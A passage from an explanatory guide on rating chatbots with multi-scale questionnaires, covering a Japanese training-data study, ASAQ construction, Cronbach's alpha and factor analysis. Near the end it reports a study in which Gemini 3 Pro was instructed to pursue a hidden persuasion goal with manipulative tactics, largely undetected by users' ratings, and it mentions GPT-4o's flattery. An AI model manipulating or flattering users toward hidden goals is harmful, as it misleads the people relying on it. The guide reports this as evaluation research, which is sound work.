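| Consistency | Its messages were consistent and coherent | 4.41 | 3.25 | 4.81 |
| Involvement | I was absorbed in the conversation | 4.94 | 4.78 | 5.59 |
| Talk again | I want to talk with it again | 4.88 | 4.59 | 5.94 |
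| Average | | 5.06 | 4.91 | 6.27 |

The FavoriteThingsChat chatbot came first on all 13 scales, so the averages or a single rating question would have been enough to show which chatbot was best. The researchers wanted to know what distinguished each chatbot, and the raw scores don't show this well because one chatbot's general lead affects its scores on every scale.

### Level and profile

Some chatbots score higher than others on every scale, and some scales get higher ratings than others whichever chatbot people are rating. Across the three chatbots, for example, consistency averaged 4.16 and ease 6.36. The researchers adjusted the scores for both kinds of difference to find the particular effect of a training set.

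A chatbot's level is its average over all the scales. Its profile is the pattern left after subtracting the level and the usual score for each scale. For example, in school, a good student can have the best history mark in the class even though history is their weakest subject. The mark reflects the student's level, and the weakness is part of the profile.

Sugiyama and colleagues describe their adjustment only in words. The following calculation is a reconstruction from their published averages:

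adjusted score = score − average for the scale − (chatbot's average − overall average)

The overall average of the three chatbots is 5.41. For the attentiveness of the FavoriteThingsChat chatbot:

8.12 − 5.93 − (6.27 − 5.41) = +1.33

The chatbot scored 2.19 points above the average for attentiveness. Its higher overall average accounts for 0.86 of this, and the other 1.33 is specific to attentiveness. The same calculation for the EmpatheticDialogues chatbot gives 4.31 − 5.93 − (5.06 − 5.41) = −1.27, so it seemed less attentive than even its low overall average would suggest.

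The ranking of the chatbots on consistency depends on whether we compare levels or profiles. The FavoriteThingsChat chatbot had the highest score of the three, 4.81, and the EmpatheticDialogues chatbot scored 4.41. But the EmpatheticDialogues chatbot's adjusted score is 4.41 − 4.16 − (5.06 − 5.41) = +0.60, and the FavoriteThingsChat chatbot's is −0.21. When Sugiyama and colleagues write that EmpatheticDialogues improved consistency, they mean that consistency was a relative strength of that chatbot.

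The next table gives the adjusted scores for all 13 scales. The researchers' published arrows mark a significant rise or fall, at the usual 5% level or a looser 10% level. The reconstruction gives the same direction as every arrow.

| Scale | EmpatheticDialogues | PersonaChat | FavoriteThingsChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | +0.42 ↑ | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Ease | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.22 |
| Enjoyment | −0.37 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
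| Empathy | −0.47 | +0.37 | +0.10 |
| Attentiveness | −1.27 ↓ | −0.09 | +1.33 ↑ |
| Trust | −0.08 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
| Personality | +0.28 | +0.09 | −0.37 |
| Agency | +0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| Topic | −0.43 | +0.07 | +0.36 |
| Emotion | +0.59 ↑ | −0.13 | −0.46 ↓ |
| Consistency | +0.60 ↑ | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Involvement | +0.19 | +0.18 | −0.37 |
| Talk again | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

### The significance tests

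The researchers had 32 individual ratings behind each average, and they used these to test whether the adjusted scores could have arisen by chance.

They first ran a Friedman test on each chatbot. This test ranks each rater's 13 adjusted scores from lowest to highest. If the training data had no particular effect on any scale, the ranks would be random and every scale would have an average rank of about 7. The test gives the probability that chance would produce average ranks at least this far apart. It uses ranks because nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 on such a form means as much as the step from 8 to 9.

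When the Friedman test gave a significant result for a chatbot, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to find which scales were responsible. For each scale, this test ranks the 32 raters' differences from the average by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The ranks from 1 to 32 add up to 528, so each sum should be about 264 if the scale tends to be rated no higher or lower than the average. A split of 369 to 159 is just uneven enough to be significant at the 5% level.

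With 13 scales and three chatbots there are 39 possible tests, and about two would look significant at the 5% level by luck. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones. With 13 tests, the limits are 0.05 × 1/13, 0.05 × 2/13, and so on up to 0.05. The procedure finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant.

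The EmpatheticDialogues chatbot's adjusted scores for agency (+0.46) and empathy (−0.47) are further from zero than its score for naturalness (+0.42), but of the three only naturalness has an arrow, presumably because the raters differed more on the other two.

### What the training conversations changed

The largest effect by far was on attentiveness. The researchers attribute the FavoriteThingsChat chatbot's high score to its training conversations, which are long and contain many questions. Questions show interest in the other person but don't express the speaker's own feelings, which may be why the chatbot's emotion score has a downward arrow although it was the highest of the three. The EmpatheticDialogues chatbot's training conversations stop after four messages, so it hardly developed a topic and just kept producing sympathetic remarks. Users felt that it had feelings but wasn't very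 interested in the person it was talking to.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. FavoriteThingsChat differs from the other two sets in conversation length, number of questions and range of topics, and in having people speak as themselves. To show that the questions were responsible, researchers would have to vary only the number of questions, as See and colleagues did in English.

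The test may also have favoured FavoriteThingsChat, because chatting with a stranger for 30 messages, starting with a greeting, is almost exactly what the people in that data set did. The EmpatheticDialogues chatbot might have scored higher if the raters had talked to it about a problem.

None of the three sets clearly produced the impression it was designed to produce. PersonaChat had no significant effect on any scale, including personality. The chatbot trained on EmpatheticDialogues had the lowest raw score for empathy, at 4.25, but this is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. EmpatheticDialogues should teach a chatbot to empathise with its user, but on the empathy scale users rated whether they could empathise with the chatbot. They may well have found it hard to relate to a machine's sympathetic remarks without feeling that it had ignored their feelings.

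The adjusted scores for trust were among those that varied least between the chatbots. All three lie between −0.08 and +0.11, so the trust ratings differed between the chatbots by about as much as their overall averages did. No training set made its chatbot especially trustworthy or untrustworthy relative to its other qualities. Trust ratings were low for all three chatbots, and only consistency had a lower average.

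### Better predictions and worse conversations

The study also tests perplexity, which the researchers computed for every chatbot that people rated. The table compares the versions with and without the extra text. The perplexity figures are for the 1.6-billion-parameter models, each measured on held-out conversations of the kind it had learned from. The rating is the average over the 13 scales.

| Fine-tuned on | Perplexity, no extra text | Perplexity, extra text | Rating, no extra text | Rating, extra text |
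|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 16.21 | 13.05 | 5.06 | 3.20 |
| PersonaChat | 21.32 | 18.35 | 4.91 | 3.38 |
| FavoriteThingsChat | 19.05 | 17.94 | 6.27 | 6.30 |

A developer who relied on perplexity would have added the extra text in all three cases. This would have been a serious mistake for EmpatheticDialogues and PersonaChat, where users' ratings fell by more than a third and almost a third, respectively.

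The extra text lowers perplexity because it reveals part of the answer. If a test conversation comes with a note that the speaker has just lost their wallet, a model that has seen the note can more easily predict words such as "wallet" and "police", since the worker wrote the conversation to fit the situation. A real user hasn't read the note and wants to talk about something else. Sugiyama and colleagues saw that the chatbots with extra text often stuck to their subject and kept sending messages that nearly repeated earlier ones. Training on four-message conversations doesn't teach a chatbot to change the subject.

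With the extra text, the EmpatheticDialogues chatbot's consistency score fell from 4.41 to 1.50, the lowest score of any chatbot on any scale in the two published tables. Consistency had been one of its relative strengths but became a relative weakness, with an adjusted score of −0.82. The PersonaChat chatbot's five sentences about its character were supposed to make it more consistent, but its consistency score fell from 3.25 to 2.81 and its personality score from 5.19 to 3.53.

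Topic was the only scale on which both chatbots' scores held up. The researchers write that the extra text improved the topic scores, and the arrows do point upwards, but the improvement is again only relative to the other scales. The raw scores went from 5.03 to 5.00 for EmpatheticDialogues and from 5.38 to 5.03 for PersonaChat. People still thought that the chatbot had a topic it wanted to discuss, but they presumably didn't enjoy being talked at.

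The FavoriteThingsChat chatbot's average hardly changed, from 6.27 to 6.30, but its scores rose from 4.81 to 5.91 for consistency and from 6.41 to 7.09 for naturalness, and fell from 8.12 to 7.00 for attentiveness. A single overall rating might well have shown no difference between two chatbots that felt different to talk to. The ID number may have helped the model learn that one person's likes and dislikes belong together, which would make it more consistent. With 32 raters, changes of about one point could also be partly due to chance, and the researchers published no test of this.

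Perplexity also failed to predict which training set people would prefer. The researchers measured every model on a test set that combined all three kinds of conversation. Among the largest models without extra text, the one fine-tuned on the small mixture had a lower perplexity (20.55) than the one fine-tuned on FavoriteThingsChat alone (26.30), but people gave the FavoriteThingsChat chatbot the higher average rating. The mixture model had an advantage on this test because it was fine-tuned on all three kinds of conversation, but users' conversations didn't require that versatility.

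### Larger models and larger mixtures

Making the model larger lowered perplexity for every training set and in every version. User ratings rose significantly with size for only two of the five training sets, FavoriteThingsChat and the large mixture. For EmpatheticDialogues, PersonaChat and the small mixture, the relationship between size and rating wasn't significant.

The size of the perplexity improvement didn't predict where the ratings would rise either. Between the smallest and the largest model, perplexity on each dataset's own kind of conversation fell by 18% for EmpatheticDialogues, 15% for PersonaChat and 12% for FavoriteThingsChat, yet FavoriteThingsChat showed the clearest gain in user ratings. Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that in long conversations, perplexity alone can't measure what strongly affects people's impressions.

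This seems to contradict Google's finding that perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA among versions of Meena. Part of the explanation is that Google trained all its versions on the same data, while most of the mismatches in the Japanese study come from changing the data or the input. The results on model size are a closer comparison because the data stayed the same. But a non-significant result from 32 raters and four sizes is weak evidence that size has no effect. SSA also measures something different from the Japanese study's ratings, and a larger model may improve on it without seeming more attentive.

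Adding more data helped more reliably. The small mixture, which replaced part of FavoriteThingsChat with conversations from two weaker sets, got lower ratings than FavoriteThingsChat alone. The large mixture got higher ratings than either, even though two thirds of it came from the weaker sets.

The mixtures were also the only case in which extra text clearly helped. The researchers labeled each training example by putting the name of its data set in front. When people chatted with the finished chatbot, the label was always FavoriteThingsChat. The model had probably learned to tell the three styles apart, and the label made it use the style that people liked best.

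### How much weight the results can bear

The study's main weakness is that it measures each impression with one statement and one conversation per rater. If a rater misread the statement about agency, or had an unusually good or bad chat, there is no second answer to compare with the first. Sugiyama and colleagues report neither agreement between raters nor a factor analysis, a statistical method for checking whether the answers to many questions reflect a smaller number of underlying impressions.

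The published averages suggest that the 13 scales give fewer than 13 separate pieces of information, because the scores mostly rise and fall together. Across all the scales for the three chatbots without extra text, about 70% of the squared differences between chatbots come from their levels (their averages over all the scales) and about 30% from their profiles (how their scores vary from scale to scale). Attentiveness accounts for half of that 30%. A general liking for a chatbot may have influenced every answer (the halo effect), and a chatbot that makes little sense may really be worse in every way.

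Thirty-two raters is also a small group. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a reasonable assumption for a scale from 0 to 10, an average of 32 ratings would be uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. Comparisons between chatbots are more precise than this because the same people rated every chatbot, so differences in strictness between raters cancel out. Even so, the effects of about ±0.5 on emotion, naturalness and consistency need a repeat study before anyone relies on them. The effects on attentiveness are two to three times as large, and a repeat would probably confirm them. Each worker also filled in the same form 25 times, giving 325 answers, and some must have been tired by the end.

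The raters never chatted with a person under the same conditions, so although an attentiveness score of 8.12 is high for these chatbots, we can't tell how it compares with a person's score.

The conversations were all in Japanese, and people who chat in other languages may judge attentiveness or personality differently. The models date from 2021, and the largest had 1.6 billion parameters and often lost track of the conversation, so the effect sizes are out of date. The method has lasted better, and other researchers have reused it.

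### What became of the questionnaire

The NTT team and its collaborators later used the ratings to train chatbots. *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 Japanese conversations rated on 12 of the 13 statements, all except the one about being absorbed in the conversation. The team trained a language model to predict each rating, then used its predictions to train two newer Japanese chatbots with seven billion parameters. For each of the 12 scales, they had a chatbot write two replies to the same conversation, scored both, and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring one. A second method, which adjusted the chatbot directly to raise its score, worked less well.

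One person then ranked replies from three versions of each chatbot, the original and one from each training method, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on the quality in question. With the preference method, one chatbot's average rank improved from 2.14 to 1.36 on personality, from 2.19 to 1.44 on empathy and from 2.10 to 1.56 on trust, but worsened from 1.74 to 2.01 on ease. Ease of conversation is hard to improve or judge one reply at a time. The results are promising but preliminary, because they come from a single rater who judged 100 examples for each scale.

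Yoshida and colleagues also found that dull replies such as "Yes" or "I think it's good" got high predicted scores as long as they sounded natural, whichever quality the score was supposed to measure. They suspect that the original raters had partly rated naturalness on every scale. A chatbot trained for empathy or personality on such scores will partly learn to be natural and bland.

Sugiyama and colleagues took the length of their conversations from Japan's Dialogue System Live Competition, which kept its own questionnaires short. *DSLCMM* (Higashinaka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth and sixth editions, in which people talked aloud with an animated character. In 2022, the contest for casual conversation used four questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Three were about content, asking whether the conversation felt natural, whether the system responded properly to the chosen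 topics, and whether it offered new information about them. The answers to all three were spread almost identically, with 18% to 19% of people giving the lowest mark and 6% to 7% the highest. This is consistent with each person giving the same answer to all three questions, but doesn't prove it.

The organisers dropped the casual-conversation contest from the sixth edition because large language models had made it trivial to keep a chat going. They kept the other contest, in which the system plays a role in a set situation, such as helping a fellow film-club member plan a party. Raters judged what the system said, its gestures and facial expressions, and its voice.

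The seventh edition shows what a short questionnaire can miss, even with modern models. *Analyzing Dialogue System Behavior in a Specific Situation Requiring Interpersonal Consideration* (Takahashi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 systems, all running on GPT-4o. Each played an old friend who listens to the user complain about a fellow student and helps them decide what to do. The organisers designed the situation to test empathy and emotional support, but the 23 to 33 people who talked to each system answered only two questions, on whether its words and its gestures suited the conversation. The organisers ranked the systems by the average of the two ratings.

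To assess empathy, the researchers had to count how many of the optional comments praised it. The system with the most such comments used a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy and finished eighth. Five of its 31 comments (16%) praised its empathy, compared with three of 31 (10%) for the winner, a difference of only two comments. A direct question about empathy would have given them an answer from every rater.

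The two later contests also differed on how much users should talk. People who had to say more gave lower ratings when the system helped to plan a party (correlations of −0.15 to −0.24, depending on the question), but people who said more gave higher ratings when it listened to their complaints (about 0.2). These correlations were weak, but the reversal makes sense, since talking at length is a chore when planning a party but is what people want to do when they complain. Like the advantage of FavoriteThingsChat, it is a reason to be careful about applying results from one kind of conversation to another. The situation will change again in the eighth edition. Sasaki (2026) announced in the call for entries, *第8回対話システムライブコンペティション および キックオフイベント (開催 4/28) のご案内*, that teams would control humanoid robots, with a preliminary round from September 2026 and a live event in November or December.

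Sugiyama has also worked on the kind of overall measure that the 2021 study criticised. *LLM-jp Chatbot Arena*, by Kiyomaru, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes a Japanese counterpart to Arena that collected 1,498 votes on ten models in about seven months, or roughly 33 for each pair of models. That was enough to show that multilingual models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 did better in Japanese than models built in Japan, such as LLM-jp-3.1.

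## How a multi-scale questionnaire is built

The NTT researchers adapted their 13 statements from older questionnaires and used one statement for each impression. Building a questionnaire from scratch takes longer because the builders have to decide which impressions to measure, write far more statements than they need, choose an answer format and a group of raters, try everything out and discard the statements that work badly.

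The best-documented example of a multi-scale questionnaire is the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ), which more than 100 researchers built over several years to evaluate chatbots, voice assistants, animated characters and robots.

### Deciding what to measure

Psychologists call an impression such as trust a construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers ask about things that should depend on it, but these questions may not fully capture it. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, gives the example of defining user satisfaction as whether the system met the user's expectations. By that definition, someone who expected nothing would be satisfied with a poor chatbot.

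One way to find out which impressions matter is to ask people. Clark, Pantidi and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes a Good Conversation? Challenges in Designing Truly Conversational Agents*, interviewed 17 university students and staff, who valued mutual understanding, trustworthiness, active listening and humour. They named similar qualities for conversations with machines, but described them in almost purely functional terms. A questionnaire statement about trust taken from friendship research might therefore measure the wrong thing in a chatbot. The interviewees mostly knew assistants such as Siri, and people who talk to a modern chatbot for company might answer differently.

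The ASAQ group started from published research instead. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2020) report in *The 19 Unifying Questionnaire Constructs of Artificial Social Agents* that 81 studies from one conference had used 89 questionnaires to measure 189 constructs. Many were near-duplicates, such as bonding, friendship, closeness, rapport and intimacy. Sorting all 189 at once was too hard, so 49 researchers first assigned them to seven broad categories, and 23 then grouped similar constructs within each category. Three judges merged the overlapping groups into 19 constructs. Some of these have several parts, so the finished questionnaire has 24 scales.

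Finch and Choi did something similar for research on open-domain chatbots, but did the sorting themselves. Their eight dimensions are grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality. They left out factual correctness because they thought it mattered only for systems built to share knowledge. That choice looks odd now that people ask chatbots about all kinds of things.

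Two older sources are questionnaires for spoken systems. SASSI, which Hone and Graham published in 2000, has 34 statements about the accuracy of the system's responses, likeability, mental effort, annoyance, speed, and whether users know what they can say. With PARADISE, Walker's group used a questionnaire about practical matters such as pace and ease of use, and added up the answers to get one satisfaction score.

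| Impression | ASAQ | Eight dimensions | SASSI | PARADISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | yes | no | no | no |
| Trust | yes | no | no | no |
| Consistency | yes, as coherence | yes | no separate scale | no |
| Enjoyment | yes | yes, as engagingness | yes, as likeability | no |
| Emotion | whether the agent seems to have feelings | whether it understands the user's | no | no |
| Personality | yes | no | no | no |
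| Ease of use | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Speed | no | no | yes | yes |

The ASAQ is the only one of the four with scales for trust and attentiveness. But it reflects the interests of a conference on virtual characters, and three of its scales measure appearance, so they are not useful for a text-only chatbot.

### Writing the statements

Eight members of the ASAQ group proposed 431 statements, about 17 for each scale. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a new questionnaire on chatbots' personalities. Its developers wrote most of the initial 127 statements themselves, because many statements in questionnaires about people don't fit machines. A chatbot can't keep things "neat and tidy", for example. They described behaviour instead of using adjectives, so that a designer could see what to change. Four experts then helped them cut the list to 90.

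Each statement should contain one idea. *Talk2AI* (2026), a study of persuasive conversations, used a trust scale in which one statement combined feeling at ease with language models and freely sharing ideas with them. Someone who feels at ease but worries about privacy cannot answer it accurately. The NTT statement for attentiveness has the same problem, because a chatbot can seem keen to talk without seeming interested in the user.

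Builders can also check whether a statement suggests the construct they had in mind. In *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) showed experts the definition of a scale and four statements, and asked them to pick the two that belonged to the scale. A statement passed if more than 70% of the experts recognised it, which means at least eight out of ten. If the experts had only guessed, a statement would have passed about 5% of the time. The researchers meant their formula to correct for guessing, but it subtracts the chance rate and then adds it back, so the result is the share of experts who were right.

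Experts assigned the final questionnaire's trust statements to the intended scale 97% of the time and its attentiveness statements every time. However, they also assigned attentiveness statements to another scale 20% of the time, compared with 4% for trust statements.

Some statements should be unfavourable. A person who ticks 5 out of 5 for everything scores 5 on a scale of four favourable statements. If two of the four are unfavourable, the researcher reverses those answers, so that 5 becomes 1, and the same person scores 3. On the ASAQ's scale from −3 to +3, reversing means multiplying by −1. A hurried reader may overlook a "not" and give the opposite of the intended answer, so a plain negative word ("a threat") is safer than a negated positive one.

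### The answer format

Chatbot questionnaires use anywhere from 4 to 101 response points. An even number leaves no midpoint, so raters have to lean one way. More points allow finer distinctions near the ends, where ratings often bunch. On the short ASAQ, which has one seven-point statement per scale, 29% of answers were at one of the two extremes, compared with 8.5% of scores on the long version, which averages three to six statements per scale.

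Labels at the ends of a scale tell raters what the numbers mean. In *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024), people rated a virtual character run by a language model on scales from 0 to 100, with end labels such as "very unsympathetic" and "very sympathetic". Without the labels, 0 could mean "not especially sympathetic" to one rater and "nasty" to another. One question asked how "unpleasant or pleasant" the interaction felt, which is more neutral than asking how pleasant it was.

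Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested the format directly. They took 50 Reddit conversations and had three models reply to each. Crowd workers judged the readability and coherence of the replies in one of four ways, with 40 workers for each:

- rating each reply from 1 to 6;
- giving each reply any number from 0 to 999, when a person's reply to the same message counts as 100;
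- doing the same, but with a program setting the value of the person's reply;
- ranking the replies from best to worst.

The table shows two versions of the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as raters' scores become more alike. Consistency means that raters see the same differences between replies, even if one rater is always harsher. Agreement also requires them to give the same scores.

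| | 1 to 6 | Against a fixed 100 | Against a calculated value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between readability and coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales give more consistent ratings than Likert scales or ranking. This held when the reference value was fixed at 100, but when it was calculated, coherence ratings were slightly less consistent than on the 6-point scale (0.81 against 0.83). Both continuous formats also gave raters a human reply to compare with, so the benefit may come from the comparison rather than the finer scale.

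The last row matters more for a questionnaire with many scales. Ratings of readability and coherence were almost unrelated on the 6-point scale but strongly correlated in both continuous formats. The researchers suspect that raters stayed close to the number they had seen. Raters who give a reply roughly the same number on every scale will look very consistent, but their second rating adds little information to the first. The 2019 study covered single replies from weak models, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to check that raters still distinguish between scales before choosing a format for its consistency.

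Question order can also affect the answers, since someone who has just said they enjoyed a chat may rate its consistency more highly. The ASAQ group randomised the order of the statements, which doesn't remove this effect but stops it from always favouring the same scales. They also mixed in 15 attention checks and excluded anyone who failed more than three.

### Who answers, and when

Finch and Choi, who found that an expert's ratings differed greatly from users' ratings, argue that the person who had the conversation should rate it. But third-party raters have practical advantages. They can judge existing conversations, and several of them can judge the same one, which makes it possible to measure agreement in a way that a single user's rating does not.

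The ASAQ has a first-person version ("I can rely on" the agent) and a third-person version ("The user can rely on" it). To compare them, Fitrianie and colleagues showed 192 crowd workers a 30-second video of a person with Honda's robot ASIMO. Half answered the third-person version, and half answered the first-person version while imagining that they were the person in the video. The researchers found no substantial difference between the versions in how well the answers within each scale fitted together, as measured by Cronbach's alpha (the calculation is below).

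This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published table gives 12 pairs of values for the first 12 scales and then repeats them for the other 12, which include trust and attentiveness. This is probably a copying error, and it means half of the comparison is missing. In the valid half, the coefficient for the agent's performance was 0.72 in the first person and 0.30 in the third. More importantly, nobody in either group had talked to ASIMO. All the later studies behind the questionnaire also used short videos, and the researchers acknowledge that people who had used the agents might have given different scores.

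Outside observers can judge some qualities more easily than others. Before the main studies, three experts predicted whether each agent would score low, medium or high on each scale. Across 29 agents, their predictions correlated at 0.92 with the crowd workers' average ratings for human-like appearance, but only at 0.39 for attentiveness, 0.32 for trust and 0.10 for coherence. If two groups of outside observers differ this much about trust, a reader's rating is a poor substitute for the user's. The choice of rater should therefore depend on the statement being rated. Only the user knows whether they were absorbed in a conversation, but a patient reader may be better at noticing that the chatbot contradicted itself.

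When people answer a question depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *Talk2AI*, people answered five short questions after each ten-turn conversation. They filled in the scale for trust in language models before chatting, because it measures a person's general attitude rather than their opinion of one chatbot.

### Piloting

A pilot study shows which statements work, provided that the conversations differ enough. In Finch and Choi's study, one of the researchers rated 100 Alexa Prize conversations. Average scores ranged from 1.00 to 1.33 out of 5 for emotional understanding and from 4.77 to 5.00 for consistency, whether the conversations were terrible or excellent overall. The chatbot didn't attempt emotional understanding, and its hand-written replies rarely contradicted each other. The researchers learned nothing about that chatbot from these scales, but dropping them would have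 been a mistake for anyone planning to test others.

The ASAQ group avoided this by choosing very different agents, with as wide a spread of expected scores as possible. Besides chatbots and robots, the videos showed a dog, a fish and a zombie. The group then cut the statements in three rounds:

1. The expert check reduced 431 statements to 207. Where too many passed, judges kept those that differed most from each other.
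2. The ASIMO study reduced 207 to 131. The group dropped statements whose ratings changed a lot between the first and third person, and those that correlated above 0.50 with another scale.
3. A study with 532 crowd workers and 14 agents reduced 131 to 90.

A questionnaire will look good on the data its builders used to select the statements, so they repeated the last study with 534 new people and 15 new agents. The ratings also give later users a standard of comparison, which the NTT study lacked. For example, the toy robot Furby scored 1.92 for usability, higher than at least 80% of the 29 agents. *Establishing reference points for artificial social agent evaluation* (Fitrianie, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer reference set.

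### One statement or several: Cronbach's alpha

With several statements for each impression, misreadings and slips of the mouse partly cancel out, and the researcher can check whether people answer the statements alike. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure. For k statements:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how far the answers spread around their average. If the statements reflect the same impression, people who score high on one score high on the others, so the total scores spread widely and alpha approaches 1. Suppose that four people answer three statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

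| Person | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The variances of the statements are 2.5, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 6, and the variance of the totals is 16.5. Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 6/16.5), or about 0.95. Suppose the answers to statement 3 were 3, 1, 5 and 3 instead. Each statement would have the same variance as before, but the totals would be 12, 9, 10 and 5, with a variance of 6.5, and alpha would fall to about 0.12. Statement 3 would then probably be measuring something other than trust, or people would have misunderstood it.

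*Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) gives the usual cut-offs for alpha, which are above 0.7 for acceptable, above 0.8 for good and above 0.9 for excellent. In the ASAQ's two largest studies combined, alpha ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 and averaged 0.72. Eleven of the 24 scales were below 0.7, including trust (0.67) and coherence (0.68), while attentiveness scored 0.71.

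Alpha also shows what a single statement would be worth. If the statements have an average correlation of r with each other and are about equally good, then:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The trust scale has three statements and an alpha of 0.67, which implies an average correlation of about 0.40 between statements. One such statement would have a reliability of about 0.40, and six would have a reliability of about 0.80.

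The short ASAQ uses one statement per scale, and its scores correlate at 0.81 on average with the long version's. This correlation is high partly because each single statement is also part of the long scale. If a scale had three statements that correlated at 0.40 with each other, any one of them would correlate at about 0.77 with the full scale.

Using a single statement per scale can still take less of participants' time. To detect a medium-sized difference between two agents on any of the scales, Fitrianie and colleagues recommend 116 people with the 90-statement long version and 154 with the 24-statement short one. Assuming these figures are for each agent, as the underlying formula suggests, the long version needs 10,440 answers per agent and the short one 3,696. The short version therefore takes less time in total when conversations are brief, but the long one takes less when each conversation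 lasts half an hour. For most researchers, the ASAQ group recommends using all the statements for the scales they care about and one for each of the others.

A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale measures one thing. The construction study used three statements, on whether its system felt human-like, whether its answers were practical and whether the worker would use it again. Alpha was 0.91, and the researchers concluded that the statements measured one construct. But "human-like" and "practical" are different ideas, and a halo effect would also produce a high alpha. Near-identical statements also raise alpha. The ASAQ's judges deliberately kept dissimilar statements, which partly explains its modest alphas.

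### Factor analysis

Factor analysis calculates the correlation between answers to every pair of statements and looks for groups of statements that correlate strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. It treats each group as the result of one hidden quantity, called a factor. A statement's loading measures how strongly it is linked to its factor. In the simplest case, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers to that statement that the factor accounts for.

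In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), the four trust statements had loadings from 0.87 to 0.92, so the factor accounted for about 81% of the variation in answers. The ASAQ's loadings averaged 0.64, which corresponds to about 41% of the variation.

In exploratory factor analysis, the program sorts the statements into groups. The Chatbot Usability Scale was built this way. Its developers drafted 42 statements from published research and from interviews and surveys of designers and users, and the analysis reduced these to 15 statements in five groups. A later version has 11 statements. Russian psychologists Rafikova and Voronin (2025) adapted the scale for chatbots based on generative AI and tested it on 207 people. Alpha was 0.81, and when 98 of them answered again one to two months later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83.

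The Russian version has three factors: the quality of the dialogue and information, the quality of the chatbot's functions, and how easy the functions are to find and use. The 11-statement version has only one statement each on privacy and response time, and a single statement can't form a factor, which partly explains the drop from five factors to three. None of the three factors covers whether the chatbot seemed attentive or trustworthy, so a chatbot could score well and still seem cold to users.

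Researchers have to decide how many factors to keep. *Talk2AI* initially found signs of a second factor in its trust scale, but kept a single factor with seven statements because some statements belonged to both factors.

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which statements belong together and test how well that grouping fits the answers. The ASAQ group tried this with all their scales at once, but the model was too complex and produced an impossible negative variance. They then tested smaller sets of closely related scales, which fitted well, scoring 0.93 to 0.97 on an index where 1 is best and 0.90 is the usual minimum. This supports the way the statements are assigned to scales, although nobody has fitted the whole questionnaire in one model.

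### Current practice

Few recent studies of language models go through all these steps. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), which tested a virtual child for training helpline volunteers, comes close to following the ASAQ group's advice. It used the full ASAQ scales for engagement, attitude and two kinds of believable behaviour, and the short version for everything else.

The largest recent study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), relied on single statements. About 6,800 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear in one condition, and not to deceive in the other. Afterwards, participants rated eight statements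 from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for five of them.

| Statement (shortened) | Health, told not to deceive | Health, told to manipulate | Policy, told not to deceive | Policy, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was knowledgeable | 2.78 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 4.36 |
| It was balanced and objective | 2.48 | 2.64 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Its main priority was helping me decide | 2.73 | 2.99 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
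| It was helpful | 2.71 | 3.16 | 4.25 | 4.24 |
| It repeated its points | 4.25 | 3.98 | 3.22 | 3.27 |

The participants rated the chatbot after they had given their final opinion and decided whether to risk or give up part of their payment. This order kept the ratings from influencing the behaviour the researchers most wanted to measure, but someone who has just spent money on a chatbot's advice may want to think well of it.

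The ratings differed widely between topics but barely changed with manipulation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions called for it, and 8.8% when they didn't. The helpfulness rating was the same in both cases, and the ratings for balance and for putting the user first fell by only 0.20 and 0.14. In the health conversations, people rated the manipulative version higher on all four favourable qualities. Participants in the policy conversations also tended to agree that the chatbot's main priority was helping them decide, though it had been instructed to win them over. As with GPT-4o's flattery, even a well-built trust scale might not have detected the manipulation.

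## How reliable multi-scale ratings are

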